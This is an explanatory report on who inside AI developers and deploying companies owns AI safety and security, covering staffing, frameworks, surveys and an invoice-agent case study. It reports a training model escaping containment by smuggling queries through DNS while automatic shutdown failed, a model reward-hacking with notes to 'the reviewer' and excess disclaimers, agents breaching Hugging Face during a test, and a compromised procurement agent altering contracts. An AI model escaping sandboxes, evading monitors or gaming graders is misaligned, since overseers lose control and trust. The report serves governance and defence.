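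SB 53 defines a critical safety incident quite narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, although the law has a separate category for a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so OpenAI may not have had to report it as a loss of control. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which OpenAI takes in roughly every 13 minutes, based on the annual revenue of about $40 billion reported by ETV Bharat.

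SB 53's main effect may be to make developers keep their own promises, because it is illegal for them to publish a framework and then ignore it. This also gives companies a reason to promise less. Neither SB 53 nor the Code requires a regulator's approval before a release or specifies whether alignment and security should have one manager or two.

### How Anthropic moved its staff

Published frameworks describe who has formal authority. Anthropic's security team exercised authority in practice in early April 2026, when it directed a company-wide effort to harden defences. Anthropic reports that the effort took precedence over other work, including research, where necessary.

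The security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its new Mythos model was valuable enough to attract well-funded attackers. Staff were using so many autonomous agents that the usual ways of controlling and monitoring access were no longer enough, and engineers were adding infrastructure quickly.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers rotated out of pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before its members could return to their previous work. Most teams had met them by early summer.

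The engineers reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to model weights or customer data. They set the computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. Almost all of this is conventional security engineering, which is probably why product engineers with no alignment background could do so much of it.

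Anthropic also took people off longer-term security research. In May it moved the deadline for the first phase of two such projects from 15 May to 30 September. One was a prototype of how its main work would run under extreme security, and the other was a way to verify that a model's output comes from a particular set of weights. In October Anthropic judged that it had broadly completed both, although it had put little effort into matching physical security for the first.

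Exit criteria are a sensible way to run an emergency effort because without them, managers can pull their engineers back as soon as the pressure eases, or security can keep them indefinitely. But meeting the criteria fixes only the problems somebody thought to include, and this effort missed evaluations. Anthropic correctly points out that its internal security did not contribute to the break-ins it disclosed in July, because they started in a partner's environment, but Anthropic made the decision to let a partner run such a test.

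Alignment concerns have overridden the schedule too. In February Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview after finding signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to score well with a grader that was supposed to reward honesty. Anthropic went back to a version from before the problem and changed the training environments. The security effort is stronger evidence of what the company will give up, because it took many people months, while this decision lost days of computing.

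### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI slowed its work twice in the three months after the Hugging Face breach. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause, announced on 18 August, in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. Engineers used the time to harden the research systems and extend monitoring. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, until 28 August according to Business Standard.

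The second pause followed an escape on Sunday 20 September. A research model in training had to identify the author of a blog post from clues, and its search tools returned nothing useful. Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026) explains that the model found a gap in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. It hid questions inside requests to that system and got a public chatbot to answer. It first asked for the capital of France, as a test, and then sent 18 more messages.

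The first answer arrived at 9:50. The monitoring system raised its highest alert 12 minutes later, and a reviewer saw it at 10:05. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued until someone stopped it by hand at 12:34.

OpenAI took minutes to notice its agents in September, compared with days in July, and almost all the delay came afterwards. Staff should have paused the run by about 10:32 under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts, but they were two hours late. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as blaming the failed automatic stop for "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

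Infobae concludes that the real problem was waiting for a person to decide. A working automatic stop would have made the decision unnecessary, so the technical fault was at least as important. Still, nobody present seems to have been sure that they had both the authority and the duty to end the run. Under the August procedure, the safety, security and research teams are alerted together, and "those teams" are expected to pause the activity. When three teams share a duty, each may assume that another is handling it. OpenAI hasn't said whether that happened here.

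The pause that followed covered training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI would not restart until it had confirmed that its fixes worked and done more adversarial testing. It also abandoned the escaped model and planned a new run with better alignment training. Resuming therefore required work by both alignment researchers and operational security staff, whereas before the 7 July restart OpenAI had mainly repaired a server.

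OpenAI disclosed in November that the pause lasted 11 days. It was voluntary, and no one outside the company had a vote on when it ended. Micah Carroll, whom Infobae describes as the head of preparedness, announced that the models would stay off until OpenAI had strengthened its systems further.

### Safety cases and reviews at each stage

On 28 September, while the pause was in force, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It wants these documents to eventually become safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an aspiration, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

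A safety case of this kind needs both professions. The guidelines, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises them, ask for evidence on at least these points:

- Reviewers have removed training tasks that reward cheating, and graders penalise attempts to exploit the test environment.
- The developer tracks how often the model recognises a test, and has set a level at which work stops.
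- Automated graders can't see the model's reasoning.
- Earlier versions of the model have attacked the sandbox and every service it can touch, and engineers have closed the gaps.
- Agents' transcripts go into storage that nobody can alter.
- A live monitor can alert someone on call and pause the run automatically.

Alignment researchers would supply most of the evidence for the first three points, and security engineers for the next two. Evidence on the monitor would have to come from both. If one person has to approve the whole document, they will have to judge evidence from a field they may not know well. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model.

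By November OpenAI required a version of this. According to Raj, every research job that uses a model as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. This puts many more people's work under review than a release framework does, because it also covers models that aren't serving customers, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face while taking a test.

OpenAI now requires a safety review before employees can use a model outside research, and another before the model is released to the public. During research, when nobody can be confident of a model's alignment, the company relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. Security engineers' objections should therefore carry the most weight early on, and alignment researchers' objections should carry more weight as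 release approaches. OpenAI says it held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

OpenAI says its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee, but doesn't commit to this for every decision. Since 16 November, four outside organisations have also had agreements to assess its models and safeguards. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

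### Is a company known for safety research secure?

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours through third-party software. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Cathedral said the agents had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

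Both sides agree that Cathedral got in, but they disagree about how serious the intrusion was and whether it was legitimate. The intrusion happened six months after Anthropic began what may be the largest security effort any AI developer has described. The company also requires suppliers that hold its data to have security programmes, independent audits and recognised certifications.

Anthropic's priorities help explain the result. Its roadmap defines security as preventing theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models, and much of the spring effort concerned the systems that hold or run them. Anthropic says the intruders did not reach any model weights. A plan against catastrophic risk is not designed to protect salary records and customers' contact details, though these matter a great deal to the people concerned.

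Alignment research could not have prevented the intrusion, because Anthropic's models played no part in the failure. The agents belonged to Cathedral and were apparently doing what Cathedral wanted. Even a perfectly aligned Claude would not have changed the third-party software. A company's reputation for safety research is therefore poor evidence that its ordinary systems are secure, and customers should ask about security separately before sharing data. One intrusion also doesn't show that Anthropic is less secure than its competitors. Nearly every company depends on other companies' software, but few have been attacked by an AI security startup that then published the results.

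### Separate teams or a single head

When teams are separate, some work can end up with no team handling it, as happened with OpenAI's message board and the open connection in Anthropic's tests. OpenAI also has separate response plans for AI safety and cybersecurity incidents, so somebody has to decide which kind an incident is early on, when the evidence is weakest.

A single head can settle such questions quickly and move people where they are needed, but that person's blind spots can become the whole company's. Someone who rose through alignment research may underrate a dull problem such as an old supplier account, and a former security chief may treat a model's tendency to look for loopholes as solved once engineers have closed the latest one. Disagreements also stay inside one department, so the chief executive and the board may never hear about them.

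OpenAI's reorganisation in July merged safety with research and apparently left security where it was. This lets safety staff influence training while it is happening, when changes are easiest to make. But the executive responsible for improving the models is then also responsible for the people who might want to delay them. The reorganisation can't have caused the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI's main mistakes came before it, in May, June and early July. It also didn't prevent the confusion in September.

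How a company combines the judgements of its alignment and security heads may matter more than how many departments it has. Suppose each head would spot 80% of the releases that ought to be stopped, and would wrongly object to 5% of the sound ones. If the two judge independently, the rule for combining them makes a large difference:

| Rule | Dangerous releases that go ahead | Sound releases delayed |
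|---|---|---|
| Either head can stop a release | 4% | 9.75% |
| Both must agree to stop it | 36% | 0.25% |
| Only one head has a say | 20% | 5% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any two independent reviewers who are sometimes wrong. If either head can stop a release, there will be roughly twice as many unnecessary delays but far fewer missed dangers. In practice the two heads won't be fully independent. They may read the same test results, and if both report to the executive who wants to ship the model, both may hesitate for the same reason. Giving at least one of them a separate route to the board would preserve more of the benefit.

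The same rule suits experiments, but either profession should also be able to stop a run, and both should have to agree before it restarts.

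## Who is responsible in an organisation that uses someone else's model

An AI developer deciding whether to stop a model can ask both its alignment researchers and its security engineers. A company that buys an agent usually has security staff or a contractor, but nobody who studies how models behave. It can't inspect the tasks and data used to train the model, and the developer may replace the model with a version that behaves differently. The company still controls what job the agent does, what data and tools it can use, and what permissions it has.

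The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, addresses organisations that use someone else's model. It distinguishes the actions an agent may take from its freedom to decide when and how to take them. The agent's tools mostly determine what it may do, while its instructions and the amount of human involvement determine how freely it decides. The deployer can adjust all of these. One company's agent might draft replies for a clerk to send, while another's, using the same model, might pay bills unattended.

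### Five actors in the industry's brief

The Frontier Model Forum's June 2026 brief on agent security divides responsibility among five kinds of actor:

- Model developers anticipate how people will use their models, assess the general risks, and keep working on defences against prompt injection and false entries in an agent's memory.
- Providers of tools and harnesses supply parts that others build into agents.
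- Deployers sandbox the agent, limit its privileges, check what goes in and out, watch for odd behaviour and, where appropriate, keep logs.
- Third parties, such as merchants and websites that agents visit, may be able to detect how much authority an agent has.
- Users choose what to use an agent for and which permissions to grant it.

Unlike CoSAI's framework, the brief has no separate entry for the cloud platform. It also defines harness providers but assigns them no duties, which is strange given its advice to enforce limits in the harness.

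A company that buys a finished agent may also struggle to tell which role on the list it has. The Forum describes deployers as those who serve an agent to users, and users as those who acquire and use one. By these definitions, the vendor could be the deployer and the company only a user, even though the company's staff may control the mailbox and the permissions. If the vendor and the company each think the other is the deployer, neither will do the deployer's work.

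The Forum's members are large AI developers, and its division of responsibilities leaves much of the practical work to their customers. This is partly justified, since a developer can't limit access to a mailbox it doesn't run. But the brief mostly describes what each actor can do rather than must do, so a customer couldn't use it to hold anyone to account.

### Stricter advice from governments

Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend stricter limits. Their joint guidance from May, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. It also suggests asking whether a repetitive task is worth doing at all, because dropping it may be safer than automating it.

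The Forum, by contrast, accepts that skilled and risk-tolerant users may choose agents for high-stakes work, and asks deployers to weigh security against usability. An organisation that followed the agencies' advice would probably not let an agent pay its bills. Singapore's framework is closer to the Forum's position. In one arrangement it describes, the agent works alone until it reaches a critical step, such as a payment above a set amount, which a person must approve.

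The agencies and the Forum also seem to disagree about whether agents need a new discipline, though their practical advice is similar. The agencies want organisations to manage AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks, because AI systems run on ordinary hardware and networks. The Forum holds that those frameworks were not designed for the new problems that agents bring, but still recommends them for infrastructure. The agencies concede that rules made for human staff don't always suit agents. They also warn that an agent may behave differently during an evaluation, which few ordinary security teams would know how to check.

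### An agent that answers invoices

Suppose a furniture maker with 200 employees buys an agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. A software vendor built the agent on a large developer's model and runs it on a rented cloud platform. The agent reads the accounts mailbox, compares each invoice with the order, answers suppliers' questions by email, and adds approved invoices to a payment list. It can also update suppliers' records. Every Friday, a clerk looks over the list and releases the payments.

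The table assigns each control to the actor best placed to provide it, with an assumption that could leave a gap.

| Control | Who should provide it | A risky assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model to ignore instructions hidden in invoices | Model developer | The company thinks this stops ordinary fraud too |
| Keep each customer's data and machines separate | Cloud platform | The vendor thinks this limits what the agent does inside one customer's account |
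| Build limits on whom the agent may email and pay | Agent vendor | The company thinks the limits are on by default |
| Turn on the limits and restrict the agent to one mailbox | The company's IT or security staff | Finance thinks IT knows which payments are normal |
| Require a phone call to confirm any new bank account | Finance manager | IT thinks finance's old rule still works |
| Make the call before releasing the money | Accounts clerk | The manager thinks the clerk sees every change of account |
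| Warn customers if its own email is hacked | Supplier | Everyone thinks a familiar address is safe |

Suppose a thief breaks into a real supplier's mailbox and writes that the supplier has changed banks and has a new account number. The email contains no hidden instruction, and the real supplier might send the same words. A model that resists every prompt injection would have no reason to refuse, because updating records is part of its job. The Frontier Model Forum suggests limiting an email agent to trusted senders or approved recipients. These limits would stop many attacks but not this one, because the email comes from a trusted sender and the reply goes to an approved recipient.

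The agent changes the account number in the supplier's record. When the next invoice arrives with the same number, the agent reports that the bank details match the record. On Friday the clerk sees the match and releases the payment.

Before the company had an agent, the clerk typed in suppliers' new account numbers and had to phone the supplier each time. Nobody abolished that rule, but it depended on the clerk seeing the change, and when the agent took over the typing, nobody reassigned the phone call. The developer had tested for injections, and the vendor had offered an option to hold changed accounts for review. IT regarded bank details as finance's responsibility, and finance thought the software checked them.

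CoSAI's rule of one accountable party for each component would not reveal this gap, because every component worked as its maker intended. The company would do better to list the outcomes it wants to avoid, as a hazard analyst would, and make one person responsible for preventing each. If the finance manager is accountable for money sent to the wrong account, the manager has a reason to ask how account numbers get changed. IT can then stop the agent from editing them.

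The company also has to repeat this exercise when the system or its use changes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement agent with broad access to an organisation's finances, email and contracts. The organisation reviews the agent's permissions only at launch, and other agents gradually come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

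Companies should set out in a contract how they divide responsibility. IMDA warns that accountability can become diffuse when several actors are involved over an agent's lifecycle, and advises organisations to define duties internally and with their vendors. The furniture maker's contract should at least state who announces a change of model, who keeps the logs, and how soon the vendor must report an incident.

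### What the surveys measure

Security companies and their advisers have published many figures on who is responsible for AI risk. Coker (2026) reports in *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations* that 65% of companies with annual revenue of at least $10 billion have a head of AI security. The figure comes from IANS, which sells research and advice to security executives, and Artico Search, which recruits them. Both could benefit if companies create more senior security posts.

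Only 73 CISOs from companies of that size answered, so 65% is about 47 companies. Roughly 13 of those (18% of the 73) have made it a dedicated job, and the rest have added it to another leadership role. Even if the 73 were a random sample, the true share could easily be 11 percentage points above or below 65%.

Coker gives the share for companies with revenue under $1 billion as 6%, but *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports that another 38% of those companies combine the role with another job. Together these make 44%, which is the fair figure to compare with 65%.

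The same CISOs reported who holds primary accountability for AI governance. At companies under $1 billion it was most often the CISO (26%), but that share fell to 11% in the middle group and 7% at the largest companies. The largest companies most often named a chief AI officer or head of AI (22%), followed by the chief information officer (CIO) (18%), though with so few respondents the difference is about three companies. Between 15% and 19% of CISOs, depending on company size, said no single executive was accountable, so a company can have a head of AI security but no one person in charge of AI overall.

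HackerOne's *The 15% Advantage* (2025) gives a much higher figure, with 84% of CISOs responsible for AI security. Oxford Economics surveyed 400 CISOs in the United States, Britain, Australia and Singapore for HackerOne in April and May 2025. HackerOne sells security testing by outside researchers, and the report recommends buying more of it. The report describes the CISOs' responsibility as "AI security" in one place and "AI security and safety" in another. The second phrase, which the report doesn't define, might include an agent that misbehaves without an attacker. Only about a third of the CISOs included AI systems in their offensive testing.

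*The CISO Report*, from the security monitoring software vendor Splunk, gives an even higher figure, with 96% of 650 CISOs overseeing AI governance and risk. This is compatible with the low IANS figures, because several executives can oversee something while only one is primarily accountable for it. All three surveys asked CISOs, and many chief legal officers or CIOs might have claimed the same responsibility if asked.

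Another common figure is that only 21% of executives can fully see what their agents are allowed to do, which tools they use or which data they access. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* (2026) takes it from a briefing by the AIUC-1 Consortium, a group that promotes a security standard for agents. The figure probably doesn't describe the more than 40 security executives who contributed to the briefing, because Digital Commerce 360 (2025) had reported it three months earlier, in nearly the same words, from a survey by Akto, a company that sells security for agents.

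Akto's *The 2025 State of Agentic AI Security Report* (2025) describes the result differently. Akto's own page gives 21% as the share of organisations with a complete, up-to-date inventory of their agents and the agents' connections to tools. It lists "100+" respondents, while Digital Commerce 360 reported hundreds. An organisation could list all its agents without knowing what each one is allowed to do, so the AIUC-1 version may overstate what the 21% know.

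It is also unclear whether executives can judge their own visibility of the agents their organisations run. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 418 IT and security professionals. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, funded the survey. Most enterprises reported strong visibility of their agents, yet 82% had agents they hadn't known about.

None of these surveys compares how often agents caused harm under different owners, so the choice of owner has to rest on argument. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a Stanford laboratory on trustworthy AI, told Help Net Security that there are no large long-term studies even of whether detailed technical standards lead to fewer incidents than general governance.

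### The CISO, a governance team or existing teams

One advantage of giving the work to the CISO is that the CISO's staff already do much of it. They manage accounts and credentials, keep logs, and have somebody on call at night in case an agent goes wrong. *AI governance needs to become part of the CISO's GRC program*, a commentary in SC Media, proposes a limited version in which the CISO makes sure that somebody assesses the security risk of each AI decision but doesn't own every decision. An AI system that can change customer records would get far more scrutiny than one that drafts marketing copy from public information.

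But many of the invoice agent's failures would have nothing to do with security. It might reject a valid invoice or promise a supplier a payment date that the company can't meet, and a security analyst would have no reason to notice either. Security staff also make mistakes. In ITPro's *Tenable co-CEO Stephen Vintz says enterprises need to get serious*, Vintz, whose company sells security software, describes an AI assistant at a large financial institution that let thousands of employees retrieve confidential documents because the security team had misconfigured it. If the same team sets up an agent and approves it, nobody independent checks the settings.

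A separate AI governance team can take a broader view, including accuracy, fairness and the law, but it may write rules it can't enforce. Even CISOs, who have engineers, find it easier to write policies than to run tests. IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* reports that 66% have a dedicated AI policy, while 71% haven't tested their AI systems. A governance team under a chief AI officer also has a conflict of interest if the company judges that officer by how much AI it adopts. OpenAI created a similar conflict when it merged safety with research.

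The remaining option is to send each problem to the team that already handles that kind. Aaron Weismann, CISO of the American health system Main Line Health, describes such a division in TechTarget's *From security to trust*. Weismann focuses mainly on stolen and poisoned data, the legal and compliance staff on regulations and permissions, data scientists on model accuracy, and product teams on adoption and efficiency. These people know their subjects, and the organisation doesn't have to build a new department.

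The false bank account doesn't fit any of those categories well. Nobody stole or poisoned company data, the agent copied the number accurately, and the product was working efficiently. Finance would recognise the fraud at once but isn't on the list. Dividing responsibility by type of problem works for familiar failures, but somebody has to assign the unfamiliar ones.

For most companies, splitting the responsibility seems best. The manager who wants the agent should answer for the results of its work, because they know what a wrong result looks like. Security staff should set its access limits and be able to suspend it. One person, on a governance team if there is one, should keep a list of the agents and their owners and decide who handles a problem when that is unclear. But a finance manager, for example, may not know what a language model is likely to get wrong, so someone has to explain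 this before the manager accepts the risk.

### Accountability without authority

Companies tend to hold the CISO accountable whatever the formal arrangement. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISO Accountability Needs an Operating Model, Not a Liability Shield*, written by the CISO of Fastly, an internet company, cites a Fastly survey in which 73% of organisations considered the CISO ultimately accountable for a breach. Only 43% said that ownership was clear, and another 43% said it was not. IT operations helped manage incidents at 69% of organisations, and cybersecurity teams did at 64%. The CISO may therefore be blamed for a breach without managing many of the people who have to fix it.

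TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) applies the warning to AI and reports experts' advice that CISOs' authority should match their accountability. At the furniture maker, a finance director might connect the agent to the payment system against the CISO's advice. If the company then loses money, the CISO may have to explain a risk that somebody else accepted.

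This argument is sound, even though CISOs have an obvious interest in it. If a company punishes someone for a decision they couldn't change, the person who made the decision has no reason to be more careful next time.

Infosecurity Magazine's *The CISO's New Liability Problem* recommends writing down, before any incident, who may approve an agent, how much autonomy it may have and who owns it. The article also cites a law firm's analysis that, since January 2026, defendants in California can't escape liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. A written record would help a CISO show that the finance director made the decision, but it wouldn't stop the agent from paying the thief. The CISO also needs the power to suspend the agent's credentials without first asking the director who wanted the agent.

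### Does every deployer need its own AI safety expertise?

An organisation that uses someone else's model is arguably responsible for testing the complete system, because nobody else can. If a furniture maker buys an AI system from a vendor, for example, the model's developer doesn't know the company's suppliers, instructions or permissions, and the vendor knows only some of them. Pritesh Parekh, chief information security officer (CISO) of the software company PagerDuty, told TechTarget that CISOs will increasingly have to assure AI systems from end to end, with teams that understand both security and machine learning.

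For a small organisation, such a team could easily cost more than the agent saves. Suppose the furniture maker gets 300 invoices a month and the agent saves ten minutes on each. That is 50 hours a month, or $24,000 a year at $40 an hour. One specialist on $150,000 a year would cost more than six times that. A bank with hundreds of agents could spread the same salary across all of them.

Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of 1Password, proposes in Help Net Security that companies without experts rely on protections built into the platforms they buy, such as sandboxes, short-lived credentials and full logs. Automated attacks would run whenever somebody changed the model, the prompt or the agent's configuration, and human experts would review only important changes in the results. Wang would test agents with access to sensitive data continuously and sample the others occasionally.

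Safeguards built into the platform would help small companies a great deal, but only if the vendor turns them on by default, and OpenClaw came with its approval step off. The vendor also can't know that a clerk at a company used to phone suppliers about new bank accounts.

A small deployer can do some useful testing without a specialist. Measuring the model's behaviour takes the most work. If IT staff send the agent 20 invoices with hidden instructions and it resists them all, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about 14% of the time on invoices like those. Checking a fixed limit takes much less work. If the software is supposed to prevent the agent from changing bank accounts, staff can tell the agent to change one by each route it has and see whether the record changes. They should repeat this after every update.

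The furniture maker therefore needs someone who knows what the agent can access, can check its limits and can switch it off. This may be an existing employee with some training or a contractor who does the same for other small firms. If the company can't arrange that, it should have the agent only draft replies, and the clerk should handle bank details and payments.

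## Whether alignment researchers can do security work, and how to staff for both

An organisation that can afford specialists has to decide which kind to hire, and whether one person could do both jobs. A typical alignment researcher could learn fairly quickly to restrict one agent's permissions, but isn't trained to design or run the security of a live system. A typical security engineer can usually tell whether an agent had permission to take an action, but isn't trained to work out why the agent took it or how often it will do so again. The evidence for these claims is fairly consistent but mostly indirect.

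### What each job requires

Anthropic advertises both jobs, so they can be compared within one company. *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* (2026) describes a job that involves protecting model weights, customer data and training infrastructure. *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* describes a job that involves running machine-learning experiments to understand and steer models' behaviour.

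| Skill | Security engineer | Alignment researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Managing identities and credentials | Deep understanding expected | Not mentioned |
| Dividing up networks | Part of the job | Not mentioned |
| Configuring clusters of machines securely | Working knowledge expected | Experience of using clusters is a plus |
| Threat modelling | Part of the job | Not mentioned |
| Reinforcement learning | Not mentioned | Experience is a plus |
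| Evaluating models' behaviour | Not mentioned | Part of the job |
| Interpretability | Not mentioned | Work with a specialist team |
| Handling incidents | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The main overlap between the two jobs is programming. The security engineer needs at least eight years of software engineering experience and deep security expertise. The alignment researcher needs significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering, and some familiarity with safety research. Some people would qualify for both jobs, but the alignment job doesn't require experience securing networks.

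Anthropic's *Infrastructure Engineer, Sandboxing* post does include incident handling and on-call duty. Security work therefore has its own specialisms, and an organisation that hires one security engineer may still have nobody who is good at managing emergencies.

Alignment researchers think about adversaries. Anthropic's sample projects for them include training models to subvert its safety techniques and measuring how well new jailbreaks work. This work should build the suspicious habits that people in the security-mindset debate recommend. But OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a service for installing software, and someone would have needed to know the network to find that route in advance.

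These job advertisements all come from one developer, Anthropic, and describe what it hopes for in applicants, so they are better evidence of how it divides the work than of what any particular researcher can do.

### How strong the evidence is

No published study appears to have compared alignment researchers and security engineers on the same task. A simple design would be to give both groups an agent with planted faults, such as an excessive permission and a training task that rewards cheating, and count how many each group finds.

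The nearest thing to a comparison is a survey of 12 professionals in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026). Respondents with a security background were more likely to worry about attacks on machine-learning systems, while a machine-learning background had no statistically significant link to concern. The paper calls this an "expertise effect".

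The result is weak. Ten of the 12 had worked in machine learning, which leaves only two people to compare them with. One of the two machine-learning tests also missed the usual cut-off, with a p-value of 0.056 against 0.05. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there is no real connection.) Kakkad and colleagues ran six tests, and a standard correction for multiple tests would lower the cut-off to about 0.008. Neither security result (0.017 and 0.035) would then count as significant. The survey also measured concern, and a concerned person may still lack security skills, such as knowing how to configure a firewall.

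*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about people who build agents, from interviews with 35 developers at IBM, each from a different product team. Nine said agents were too new for their organisation to have established guidance, expertise or clear responsibilities, and one spoke of having "zero resources available". Developers typically set an agent's limits in its prompt, and eight worried that the agent would break them.

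But the developers knew something about security. Nine described access controls, such as giving an agent only its user's permissions or preventing it from passing confidential sales data to a search engine. The other 26 may have had them too, because each developer analysed the controls for only one risk. Seventeen worried that their controls were unreliable, often because another AI model did the checking. One pointed out that such a check adds "another point of failure", a concern that a security engineer would probably have raised too.

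Everyone in the study had already worked on the risks of agents, so ordinary developers may know less. The participants were product developers, not alignment researchers, and Lee and colleagues had no comparison group of security staff. The study shows that people can build agents for a living without being well prepared to secure them, but it can't show how well an alignment researcher would secure them.

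Research on AI coding assistants suggests that experience matters. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes developers who had no formal guidance and invented their own precautions, such as restricting an agent's permissions or reviewing its changes one at a time. The precautions worked when developers used them, but less experienced developers mostly took none.

An organisation might assume that red teaming is security work, so the backgrounds of the people who do it are also informative. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 people who red-team language models. Fourteen described themselves as experts in language models or language processing, and seven said they focused on safety or security. Fifteen were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so members of professional red teams may have quite different backgrounds.

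Older studies point the same way, although they mostly predate agents. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Comissoneru, Swann and Xia, 2020) concluded from interviews with 28 organisations that practitioners were not equipped to protect their machine-learning systems or respond to attacks. In *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), 13 of 15 interviewees mentioned ordinary defences such as passwords and sandboxing, and eight mentioned a defence specific to machine learning. According to Kakkad and colleagues' summary, a 2023 study by Mink and colleagues, based on 21 interviews, found that a lack of exposure to attacks on machine learning was a main obstacle to awareness. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), the largest of these studies, surveyed 139 practitioners and found that prior knowledge of machine-learning security affected how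 they saw the threats.

### What a single case can show

Summer Yue's lost emails show that expertise in alignment doesn't automatically bring expertise in security. But one case can't show how common such mistakes are, and nobody has counted the alignment researchers who run agents safely or the security engineers who lose their own emails. Yue's job title made the story news, and few reporters would write about a security engineer who lost emails, so any collection of press reports will over-represent cases like hers.

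Likewise, the advice of OpenAI's on-call staff to let a hacking test continue doesn't establish how often security staff misjudge models.

Anthropic reassigned product engineers to work under its security team's direction, which is more encouraging evidence of how well people can learn the work. Alignment researchers who are strong programmers could probably do the same under supervision. Deciding which controls a system needs is much harder, and is the main reason to hire experienced security engineers.

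### Can security engineers judge a model?

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 people from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. The interviewees came from 17 organisations and included analysts, engineers, red teamers and managers. All had used language models, yet many admitted they didn't understand what the models could do. One engineer who used them every day said, "I'm not really sure what they do in the background".

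Some of their explanations were doubtful. Many blamed a model's false statements on poor data or missing context, and one manager said a technical system has no bias unless somebody builds it in. In fact, models regularly pick up unintended biases from training data. Thurner and colleagues warn that security experts may misidentify the causes of a model's failures. Someone who thinks a model fails only because it lacks information will try to fix it by supplying more, which may do little if the model has learned to cheat.

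The same people did well on security without help. Many participants raised prompt injection, although the interviewers had left it off their list of risks. One red teamer had found a badly configured AI assistant that gave access to all employees' salaries. Another asked for incident response plans specifically for attacks on language models.

They also understood how people come to trust a tool too much. Almost all gave over-reliance the highest risk rating, and a few admitted that they didn't always check a model's output. One manager described how a team skips a review once because the model has been right so far, then skips it again, until the team has handed decisions over to the model without noticing. An alignment researcher who designs a human approval system would benefit from hearing this.

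The study concerns models as tools for security staff, so it doesn't test whether the staff could recognise a misaligned agent. The participants were volunteers with experience of language models, so security staff in general probably know less about these models.

Some of a security engineer's usual assumptions also no longer hold with agents. *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) lists several, including that a person makes the critical decisions, that users behave predictably, and that logs are reliable. An agent's own account of what it did may not match its actions. The paper describes the technical knowledge needed to red-team agents as "a rare skill".

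Working in security doesn't guarantee that someone will build a well-controlled agent either. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) reviews 100 papers on agents for tasks such as finding software flaws. It found that 95% of the agents could work fully autonomously, but only 13% had a layer of guardrails and only 13% included any human review of their work. This is only mild evidence about security engineers, because research prototypes need fewer protections than products and some of the builders may have been machine-learning specialists.

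Experts can also be overconfident in their own field. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of 303 users, found that only 2.7% identified deception carried out through an AI agent, and that experts in the relevant subject were more susceptible than others. The participants were ordinary users, not security staff, but the result is a reason to test how well people judge agents instead of inferring it from their credentials.

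### Why cybersecurity staff take little interest in alignment

People who have worked in both fields offer several explanations for this. One is that vendors have sold security teams supposedly revolutionary AI products for more than a decade, and many were disappointing, so warnings about powerful AI sound like more marketing. This may explain some of the scepticism, but it doesn't seem to keep people away from AI. Many participants in Thurner and colleagues' study were eager to adopt language models because they feared falling behind attackers and competitors.

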